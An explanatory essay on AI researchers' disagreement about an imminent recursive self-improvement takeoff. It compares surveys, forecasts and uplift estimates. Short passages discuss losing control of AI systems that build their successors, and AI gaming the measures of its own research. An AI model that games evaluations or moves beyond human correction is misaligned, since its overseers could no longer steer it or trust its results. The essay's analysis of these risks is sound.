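# How AI researchers disagree about an imminent self-improvement takeoff, and how that shapes their concern about losing control

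## What the disagreement is about

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which are then even better at building AI. AI researchers disagree about whether this process is about to start, how far and how fast it would take AI beyond human ability, and whether people could keep control of the resulting systems. Some expect it to be well under way in 2027. Others expect AI to speed up research by a useful but modest amount, and some doubt that the process can run without people.

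The argument goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good asked what would happen if people built an "ultraintelligent machine", meaning one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

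Good gave a reason to think that better machines could follow, but he didn't say when, or how much work each improvement would take. If each improvement were harder than the last, progress could slow even as the machines became more intelligent. He also started with a machine that beats people at everything, while the present debate starts with AI that can do the work of AI researchers and perhaps little else.

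The term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) has no settled definition. For Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, it means an AI system creating a better AI system, which creates a better one in turn. The AI company Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic wrote that AI had not reached that point and was not bound to, though the same essay described its Claude models writing most of the company's new code. Two people can therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about whether RSI has begun. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts that RSI has no single starting moment, but still finds it useful to speak of a point at which it has clearly begun in earnest, with people increasingly out of the loop. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of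 Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that even the word "self" is loose, because in the process that companies describe, a model helps to build a different model.

Takeoff is the period, fast or slow, in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. People in the field also call a fast takeoff "FOOM", as the host of the blog Noahpinion notes when introducing Naam's sceptical guest essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). An intelligence explosion is a fast takeoff driven by recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which each round of progress comes sooner than the last. Some definitions add that past a certain point the process sustains itself and no longer needs human intervention, including the one Field, Douglas and Krueger gave the researchers they interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*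 (2026).

All this was speculative until AI companies began to pursue RSI in earnest. It became pressing in 2026. In early November, Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, disclosed that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating AI progress (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). The same week, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was based on access to the company's internal evidence, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical pace.

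### Four questions that people run together

The disagreement about whether AI will soon improve itself covers four questions: when AI will be able to do AI research, how much faster progress will then become, how long the speed-up will last, and whether people will still be in control at the end of it.

Knowing when AI research will be automated doesn't tell us how much faster progress will become. A laboratory whose AI can do everything its researchers do still has a limited number of chips, which it has to divide between running the AI researchers and running their experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, expects that automating AI research would by itself make progress two to three times faster. That would be a large change, but not an explosion if progress then stayed at that rate.

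An explosion requires each round of AI improvement to make the next one faster. Suppose the first round after automation takes twelve months. If each later round takes three quarters as long as the one before, five rounds take about three years. If each instead takes a quarter longer than the one before, because the easy ideas have gone, five rounds take more than eight years. The first twelve months would look the same in both cases. Davidson treats whether an explosion would follow full automation as a separate question from when full automation will arrive. METR's assessment persuaded him strongly that full automation is closer than he had thought, but only moderately that an explosion would follow, which he thinks "could go either way".

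Whether people would lose control of AI is a separate question. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or steer AI systems whose actions have large effects. Anthropic expects full RSI to increase this risk, since a system that builds its own successor also influences how that successor behaves. Fast progress adds to the risk because it leaves people less time to notice and repair faults. But people could still keep control through fast progress, or lose it during slow progress by handing over one decision after another for twenty years and then finding that they had no way to take them back.

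Researchers can agree on when AI will automate AI research but disagree about what will happen next. For example, two hypothetical researchers, Mara and Ivo, might both see a 50% chance that AI will do all of a leading laboratory's research by the end of 2028. Ivo expects the pace of progress to double at that point, then return to about its earlier level by 2031, because good ideas will get harder to find and experiments will still have to wait for chips. He expects people to keep choosing the goals and checking the results throughout. Mara expects progress to become ten times faster within months, because each generation of AI will be better at building the next. By the end of 2029, she expects systems that no person can understand, let alone correct.

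The later answers are also independent of one another. Mara could keep her whole forecast and still believe that AI systems will supervise one another well enough for people to stay in charge. Ivo could keep his and still be alarmed, as Davidson is. Davidson thinks society cannot handle even the two- to threefold speed-up that would come without any explosion. Mara and Ivo are invented, but the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed were split in a similar way. They largely agreed about the path up to AI that develops AI on its own, and disagreed about what comes after.

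### What the dates are dates for

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters usually give either a median date, by which they think AI is as likely as not to have reached that level, or a probability that it will do so by a certain year. The stated level varies a great deal between forecasters.

Full coding automation is among the nearest milestones. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, calls it the Automated Coder. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the milestone as the point where a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could reach this point while its engineers were still very useful, as long as they were less useful than the AI.

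The group's next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), covers all of AI research, including research judgement, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a company as having a SAR when it would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A SAR need not be good at anything besides AI research. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) must be better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it must outdo the best lawyers and economists as well as the best programmers.

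Large surveys of AI researchers have mostly covered "high-level machine intelligence" instead, defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Every task" includes plumbing and nursing, which need capable robots, and "more cheaply" excludes a machine that outperforms a surgeon at ten times the cost. The same person could expect a SAR in 2028 and high-level machine intelligence in 2045 without contradiction. It is therefore a mistake to call the gap between a survey's median for high-level machine intelligence and a forecasting group's median for a SAR a disagreement.

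Smaller changes of wording also matter. According to an essay in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter of the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, the choice of definition can double or triple the median forecast for people who expect powerful AI within a few years. Cotra had earlier defined AI research as fully automated if the leading company could dismiss its entire technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. The essay places three thresholds around that one.

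- *Adequacy*: AI can make at least some progress with no people at all.
- *Parity*: removing the AI would slow research more than removing the people would.
- *Supremacy*: removing the people would speed research up.

Cotra guessed that AI would take a couple of years to go from adequacy to parity, then reach supremacy within another year. Three forecasters who agreed on that timeline could still give dates three years apart for "AI that automates AI research" if each had a different one of these thresholds in mind.

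Forecasts also differ in what they assume. When the AI Futures Project's forecasters wrote in November 2026 that a SAR would likely arrive in 2027, they assumed that nobody would deliberately slow development. A forecaster who expects governments to step in may give a later date while holding the same view of the technology. Some forecasts also concern events outside the laboratory. Mowshowitz lists several events that people may have in mind when they talk about timelines, including a new capability, an effect on the physical world, and the "Point of No Return" after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. These events can be far apart in time. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, takes RSI seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

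### Uplift and acceleration

Much of the evidence in this debate consists of multipliers ("three times faster", "twice as productive"), and they measure different things. Uplift is how much more productive AI makes a worker or a team. Acceleration, usually the smaller number, is how much faster AI capability as a whole improves than it did before.

A research team might spend half its time writing code and half on other work, such as deciding what to test, reading results and talking to colleagues. If AI makes only the coding three times faster, four weeks of work takes two weeks and about five days, so the team's overall speedup, or uplift, is 1.5. The team might do somewhat better by shifting effort towards the work AI has sped up. Kwa (2026), in a note on researcher uplift at Anthropic, uses a standard economic model that allows for this shift and gives an uplift of the square root of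 three, about 1.7.

The team also needs computing power, because an idea about how to train a model is of little use until someone has tested it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes the dependence as mutual, since researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work, and computing power is useless without researchers to come up with experiments worth running. If the team's supply of chips stays fixed, it has more experiments ready but no more computing power to run them.

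How much this costs depends on how far clever work can stand in for experiments. A rough formula comes from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay by the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt about one of Anthropic's models:

research progress = (labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

If labour rises to 1.5 times its previous level and computing power is unchanged, research goes 1.25 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes only about two thirds of AI progress to this kind of research and the rest to larger training runs, which the team's faster coding does not enlarge. Overall progress is then two thirds of 1.25 plus one third of 1, or about 1.17, so a threefold gain in coding speed makes overall progress about 17% faster. The exponents are guesses, and others that Greenblatt finds plausible give results from 9% to 22%. Even if coding took no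 time, the team would still have the other half of its work to do, and overall progress would be only about 31% faster.

Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up AI progress 1.7-fold is a much bigger deal than making employees 1.7 times as productive. By Greenblatt's numbers, if computing power stayed fixed, staff would have to work about 3.7 times as fast to achieve that speedup, and about 5.3 times as fast to double the pace of progress.

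Uplift comes in several kinds. Redwood Research distinguishes a company whose staff all work four times as fast from one with four times as many staff, and considers the speedup a much larger gain. In a survey of AI use at work, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value, since people may use AI to quickly do tasks that they would otherwise have reasonably skipped. The share of a company's code that AI writes does not measure uplift, and Redwood Research finds it hard to estimate uplift from it.

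The difficulty with acceleration is finding its cause, since a company that buys more chips will progress faster whether or not AI is helping its researchers. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration therefore has two parts, according to Cotra. Capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research, rather than more computing power or other inputs, must be a plausible cause.

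## What surveys and interviews show about who expects what

The different communities have mostly answered different questions at different times, so the dates they predict are hard to compare. The study that most directly compares researchers at company labs and universities is also one of the smallest.

### Laboratory staff and academics

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited to talk about the automation of AI research. They found seven by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and related topics, and eight through workshops at NeurIPS and ICLR, two of the largest machine learning conferences. The other ten came through personal connections and recommendations. The interviewers encouraged participants to suggest people who might disagree with them.

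Seven of the 25 participants worked at a frontier laboratory and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked for nonprofits. All eleven current and former laboratory staff were research scientists, while five of the nine academics were PhD students. Comparing laboratory staff with academics therefore also means comparing more senior people with more junior ones.

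The interviewers asked how participants expected AI to accelerate AI research, whether they expected an intelligence explosion, and which parts of that idea they doubted. They didn't ask for a date in any of the 14 core questions, so the study has no median timeline. It is more useful for understanding how people imagine research becoming automated.

Participants had similar expectations for the early part of that path. Seventeen expected AI to start by making programmers faster, then become more autonomous until it could make scientific discoveries. One laboratory researcher thought a model that is really good at coding would need only a little more work to be very good at machine learning research, and that superhuman research would follow.

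The interview participants disagreed about whether current methods can produce AI that matches human AI researchers. Laboratory staff mostly saw a clear path of incremental improvements. Academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. Former laboratory staff were split, and those from industry and nonprofits mostly expected obstacles. In a later essay about the interviews, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), the lead interviewer counted 21 people who had taken a clear position. Twelve of them expected the scaling trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers.

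Some researchers didn't fit this pattern. One professor expected AI to search through the choices that go into building a model, and saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change the direction of a field, since even experts can't tell in advance which ideas will. But the student expected AI to find much more efficient methods for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, within a year or two. Some people who count as sceptics in this debate expect AI to handle every part of research quite soon, except producing ideas that change a field.

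Fifteen participants distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, because AI can already produce ideas in bulk. Eleven participants named computing power as a possible limit on progress, and five named data.

Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the premise that AI could achieve RSI, but sixteen expressed doubt about explosive growth at some point in their interviews. Field describes this as doubt about the "recursive" part of RSI, meaning whether improvements would compound into a runaway process. Twelve of the 25 thought that scaling would produce AI as good as a human researcher, so at least three must have held that view and also doubted that a runaway process would follow, much like the hypothetical Ivo.

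One laboratory researcher came closest to giving a date, using a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete on its own with a 50% success rate. The researcher assumed that this length would keep doubling every four months and thought it might reach 40 hours after five more doublings, which would take 20 months, until about spring 2027. The researcher made this assumption for personal planning, and a 40-hour task is still much shorter than most research projects.

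Twenty participants said what they expected companies to do with models capable of AI research. Ten thought companies would keep the models for internal use, and four expected a public release. If the ten are right, academics will see even less of the evidence available to laboratory staff, and the two groups' views could diverge further.

The interviews are evidence that researchers disagree and of the reasoning on each side, but they can't show how common each view is. Field and colleagues did not draw a random sample, and 157 of the people they invited did not take part. Searching for authors who write about self-improvement favours people already interested in it. Some of the personal connections came from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS) programme, which trains AI safety researchers. Field alone developed the categories for the analysis, so nobody knows whether a second reader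 would have sorted the interviews the same way. For the charts, including the one that compares views of the path by affiliation, Anthropic's model Claude classified the transcripts one at a time. Misreading two or three of them would noticeably change a comparison between seven people and nine.

In July 2026, a much larger group, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". OpenAI's chief scientist was among them, and Field counted 1,224 signatures by August. With so many signatories, the expectation is hard to dismiss as the view of a few executives. But the statement doesn't show how many colleagues chose not to sign, and "could be close" doesn't specify a date.

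### Published AI researchers

The largest survey to ask AI researchers when they expect advances in AI is now three years old. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had published at major AI conferences or in journals. They answered in October 2023, so their dates reflect what researchers thought less than a year after GPT-4 came out. In July 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the series, replied to a forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), that the results of a 2024 edition "should be out soon". In early 2026, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues still treated the 2023 edition as the most recent large survey in their review for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

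AI Impacts asked some respondents when there would be high-level machine intelligence, meaning that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Other respondents were asked about the "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

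The answers for these two milestones were 69 years apart, though the milestones ought to be almost the same. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too. For both questions, respondents were also told to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt. Perhaps those who pictured whole jobs thought of more things that machines would struggle with. Anyone who quotes 2047 as the view of AI researchers is using the earlier of the two answers.

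The survey also presented the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could cause an intelligence explosion, making technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Most respondents thought this argument had at least a roughly even chance of being broadly correct. Many researchers who gave late dates for machine intelligence therefore seem to have accepted that the feedback loop could happen, but expected it to start decades later.

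Earlier editions of the survey show how quickly opinion can change. *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), a preliminary summary, gives the combined date for high-level machine intelligence as 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in the 2022 survey. The final 2022 figure was 2060, so the date had barely changed in six years. In the 2023 survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT, it came forward by 13 years to 2047. The date for the full automation of labour came forward by 48 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2164 to 2116.

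*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey, which did not ask for dates. It ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024 and drew answers from 4,260 people who had written AI papers, 77% of whom worked at universities or research organisations. One question was whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that can do most of what people can, was inevitable. About half (51%) agreed, 24% disagreed, and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. The survey did not define AGI, and someone who expected it in 2027 could give the same answer as someone who expected it in 2150.

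O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. In it, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone could share this view and still agree with the twelve interviewees who expected scaling to produce AI as good as a human AI researcher, if they believed that these automated researchers would then have to discover the methods that lead to AGI.

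### Safety leaders, panel experts and superforecasters

People who lead work on catastrophic risks from AI give much earlier dates. In a February 2026 survey, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security questioned attendees before the event, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033. Half of the respondents put the 50% date between 2031 and 2036. Nobody put it later than 2045, which is still earlier than the 2047 date from the AI Impacts survey, although that survey used a harder test that covered every task.

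The definition included manual work, and several attendees said this made them give later dates. One would have given a date one to three years earlier for jobs done on a computer. AI research is mostly computer work, so these leaders probably expect it to be automated before 2033.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to improve forecasting, has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. It regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", who have exceptionally accurate records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. In the first three waves, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote more than 460,000 words to explain their forecasts, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

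The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert's date for AGI was 2050, 17 years later than the safety leaders' median from less than three months before. The two surveys defined AGI differently, which may account for part of the gap. Over the previous nine months, both the experts and the superforecasters on the panel had raised their expectations of AI's impact.

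The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* asked about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of the hard problems from one quarter of 2025. The Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, but noted that AI might score lower on later sets of problems.

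The public and specialists can have similar expectations about the economy. The Institute and a group of economists surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public, and released the results in March 2026. In all five groups, the median person expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and annual US growth of about 2.5%, compared with the usual medium-run forecast of 2.0%. An extra half a percentage point would be economically important, but most people would not call it an explosion. An employee who expects AI to transform research inside their company may still expect the wider economy to change slowly.

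The earliest survey median comes from people who volunteered to forecast AI progress in 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their median date for AI being better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. That definition leaves out physical work, which makes an early date more likely, and volunteer forecasters are unlikely to be typical of other groups.

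### Criticism of the surveys

Critics of these surveys mainly complain that the answers depend on how the questions are worded, that the wrong people answer, and that researchers have no special ability to predict the future of their field.

The complaint about wording is well founded. Sarma and colleagues found that the framing of a question can shift forecast dates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Probabilities can move much further. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when they had to give a percentage, and 750,000 times lower when they had to give odds of "1 in X". When people have never needed a number for something, the form of the question can largely determine the number they give.

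LEAP had a subtler version of the problem. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement, reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. In the rapid scenario, AI would outcompete any human software engineer and do years of research in days or weeks. But the survey had asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched reality. If every panellist were certain that progress would be moderate, but also certain that 23% of the panel would misjudge it as rapid, the average answer for rapid progress would be 23% even though nobody gave it any chance. After readers pointed this out, the Institute changed the wording in its report.

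Forecast dates also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent to the AI Impacts survey gave three pairs of a year and a probability. As Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, the analyst has to fit a curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgement. If three people put the chance of some milestone by 2045 at 80%, 50% and 5%, the median of their 50% dates is 2045. But the average of the three probabilities is only 45%, so an analyst who averages the curves will report a later year for a 50% chance.

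Self-selection affects every one of these studies, though not always in the same direction. A person who thinks AGI is a century away is unlikely to make a career of preventing AI catastrophes, so a summit of safety leaders will lean towards early dates. Some people in the field objected that the invitations favoured one cluster of opinion, and one guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. The organisers acknowledged that the respondents were self-selected. Large surveys also depend on who chooses to reply. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors and received 4,260 usable answers, or about 4%.

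O'Donovan and colleagues object more fundamentally to asking researchers for forecasts at all. They argue that the AI Impacts survey treated respondents as if they had privileged access to the future, and that asking for probabilities hides the uncertainty and variety of opinion normal in science. They prefer to ask researchers about their own field and let them answer in their own words. Expertise in building AI is indeed different from expertise in predicting it, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, who are skilled at prediction, had underestimated progress by more than AI experts had. And without forecasts, a survey question about whether AGI is inevitable can't distinguish people who expect it next year from people who expect it next century.

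These criticisms cast the most doubt on the exact dates. A median of 2047 or 2050 depends on the wording, the analysis and who happened to answer, as well as on what researchers believe. The changes between editions are more reliable. AI Impacts asked nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so any bias from the wording was probably similar each time and can't easily explain why the median moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Sarma and colleagues found the same shift towards earlier dates in prediction markets and in models based on computing power, which have different weaknesses.

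The differences between communities also hold up, though their size is less certain. Safety leaders and LEAP's experts answered within three months of each other, so the age of the data can't explain the 17-year gap between their medians. Question wording and sample selection could explain some of it. But selection matters less when the aim is to learn what a particular community believes. The people who came to the summit are a biased sample of AI researchers but a much better sample of those who lead work on AI risk. Members of each group also disagree a lot among themselves. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

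The main gap in the evidence is that surveys rarely ask about takeoff separately from the arrival of capable AI. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, did so. It asked participants to suppose that AI had matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, and then to estimate the chance that AI progress would become more than three times faster. Mara and Ivo would answer differently, because they agree on the date but disagree about what follows. But the pilot had only eight experts and ten superforecasters, far too few to compare communities.

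The table sets the main results side by side, with the milestone that each date refers to.

| Community | Source | Date of answers | Milestone | Median or combined 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters who wrote *AI 2027* | AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development |
| Volunteer forecasters | AI Futures Project | Survey on progress in 2025 | AI better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |
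| AI safety leaders (59) | Summit on Existential Security survey | February 2026 | AI able to automate over 90% of 2025 roles | 2033 |
| LEAP experts | Forecasting Research Institute | April to May 2026 | AGI | 2050 |
| Published AI researchers (2,778 in the whole survey) | AI Impacts | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| Published AI researchers (same survey) | AI Impacts | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | 2116 |
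| Authors of AI papers, mostly at universities (4,260) | O'Donovan and colleagues | June to July 2024 | AGI, without a definition | No date requested; 51% called it inevitable |
| Laboratory staff, academics and others (25) | Field and colleagues | August to September 2025 | AI that automates AI research | No date requested |

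## The case that a takeoff will begin within a year or two

People who expect a takeoff to begin in 2027 or 2028 mostly accept some version of this argument:

1. AI is already taking over the coding in AI research.
2. The rest of AI research, including research judgement, will soon follow.
3. Once AI does the research, each generation of AI will speed up the development of the next.
4. No known bottleneck will stop this before AI far surpasses people.

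Someone who accepts every claim except the one about bottlenecks would still expect automated research soon, but would expect a much smaller takeoff, much as the hypothetical Ivo does.

The evidence is strongest for coding. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. On engineers' most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%, though another instance of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded.

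Research judgement is harder to automate, and Anthropic concedes that Claude still falls well short of people at choosing goals. But it argues that AI rarely advances through sudden insights, since ideas as important as the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Claude does well. If people only chose directions and left the rest to AI, each could steer far more research.

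Anthropic also has early evidence that Claude's judgement is improving. The company found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time when it came from the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time when it came from the best model of April 2026. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

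The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives another reason to expect research to follow coding. AI improves fastest at work that a computer can check, and *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) argues that much of AI research is like this. For example, a computer can measure how well a new model predicts text it has never seen. Cindy Wu objected that most of the work lies in finding measures that AI can't game. Patel replied that researchers could test how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether an AI trained only on text written before 1700 could work out general relativity. These tests would be hard to game, but the relativity test would require training a new model each time, which is too expensive for an automated search that tries thousands of ideas.

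Whether progress then feeds on itself depends on two opposing effects. As AI gets better at choosing experiments, each experiment teaches more, but the remaining ideas also get harder to find. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a computer simulation of AI progress, takeoff is fast when the first effect is stronger. Some runs went from a Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence within months, while in others the acceleration died out until more computing power became available. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30% chance that AI would go from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60% chance that it would take under three years. So even a forecaster from a group known for expecting fast progress thought a takeoff lasting only months was less likely than not.

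METR's assessment of Anthropic found no bottleneck that would keep progress from accelerating further. Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stall, because every capability it can measure has so far improved along the same kind of curve. Patel responds to the worry that AI will run short of good data by citing a study he funded, which compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, but that the data had improved mainly because machine learning researchers had found better ways to filter it and generate more. If so, AI that can do those researchers' work could also improve the data. These are reasons to doubt particular bottlenecks, and a new one could still appear. Anthropic has already run into one, because its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

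### The AI Futures Project's forecast of November 2026

The most detailed forecast of an imminent takeoff came out on 10 November 2026, five days after METR's assessment. In it, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all now expected a SAR to arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028.

Both forecasts are harder to test because they assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and the forecasters also urge companies to pause or slow development. If companies did so and 2027 ended without a SAR, the forecast would not have been tested.

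The forecasters began with METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical pace, and its guess that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. They took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is close to 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. The scenario in *AI 2027* doesn't reach that level until about five months later. But METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3. By the same arithmetic, AI's contribution could be from about 1.2 to 2.4, and the low end would have given the forecasters much less reason to change their forecast.

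Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive. In the simplest, they compared AI's research judgement with that of human researchers and assumed that AI's would keep improving at its recent rate until it matched that of the best humans. This gave a date of July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allowed for uncertainty in its inputs. The estimate is cautious in one respect, because it leaves out any further speed-up from automation.

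A second estimate assumes that the productivity gains AI company staff report will keep growing at a steady exponential rate, and gives the latest date, mid-2028. The forecasters think this assumption may be too conservative, but that the staff reports may be too optimistic. In March 2026, for example, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

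Anthropic has also published a graph of how much of its research and development is handled by AI at each level of automation. Extending those trends gives a SAR in late 2027, again without counting any speedup from automation. The writer Benjamin Todd made a similar calculation and concluded that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating it fully by the end of that year.

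Another estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Lifland and colleagues reasoned that each extra ECI point must recently have increased uplift by more than the point before. If that continues and staff reports of uplift are accurate, a SAR arrives in December 2027. If AI had contributed almost nothing a year earlier, the date is July 2027. They also used a simple model by Tom Davidson, which gives superintelligence in about a year if AI can keep accelerating its own progress through better software alone. That implies a SAR some time in 2027.

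They then returned to the AI Futures Model and kept only the simulated futures that matched the acceleration they had inferred. Half of those futures had a SAR by February 2027. The date is early partly because the model counts further automation, and partly because AI's judgement in the typical run they kept had already matched a median researcher's by September 2026. They also required AI to have made progress 1.2 times as fast in May 2026. This moved the dates later, because most of the runs that had reached 1.7 by November had been growing faster than that.

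Most of these dates fall in 2027, but the methods are far from independent, because nearly all rely on METR's assessment of Anthropic or on what Anthropic and its staff have reported. If Anthropic is unusual, or if the 1.7 figure is too high, several of the dates would be wrong at once.

### How the group's dates moved

The same forecasters have changed their dates several times in less than two years. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (April 2025) described a scenario in which superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later. Both can be true because a forecaster could give 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, and still think the event would more likely than not come after 2028.

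In December 2025, the group pushed back its median forecast for full coding automation by three to five years. The main reason was a change in its modelling rather than weak progress in AI. The forecasters now expected partly automated research to speed up progress less. Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, then moved their medians earlier again.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
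|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The April change came mostly from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. The AI Futures Project had thought that this length was doubling every 5.5 months. Based on new models and a revised test, Kokotajlo now estimated four months and Lifland four and a half. Kokotajlo had also thought that an Automated Coder would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with an 80% success rate, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he now thought one-year tasks would be enough.

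By August the forecasters had become dissatisfied with relying on task length, because nobody knows what length corresponds to fully automated coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. All three methods gave similar dates.

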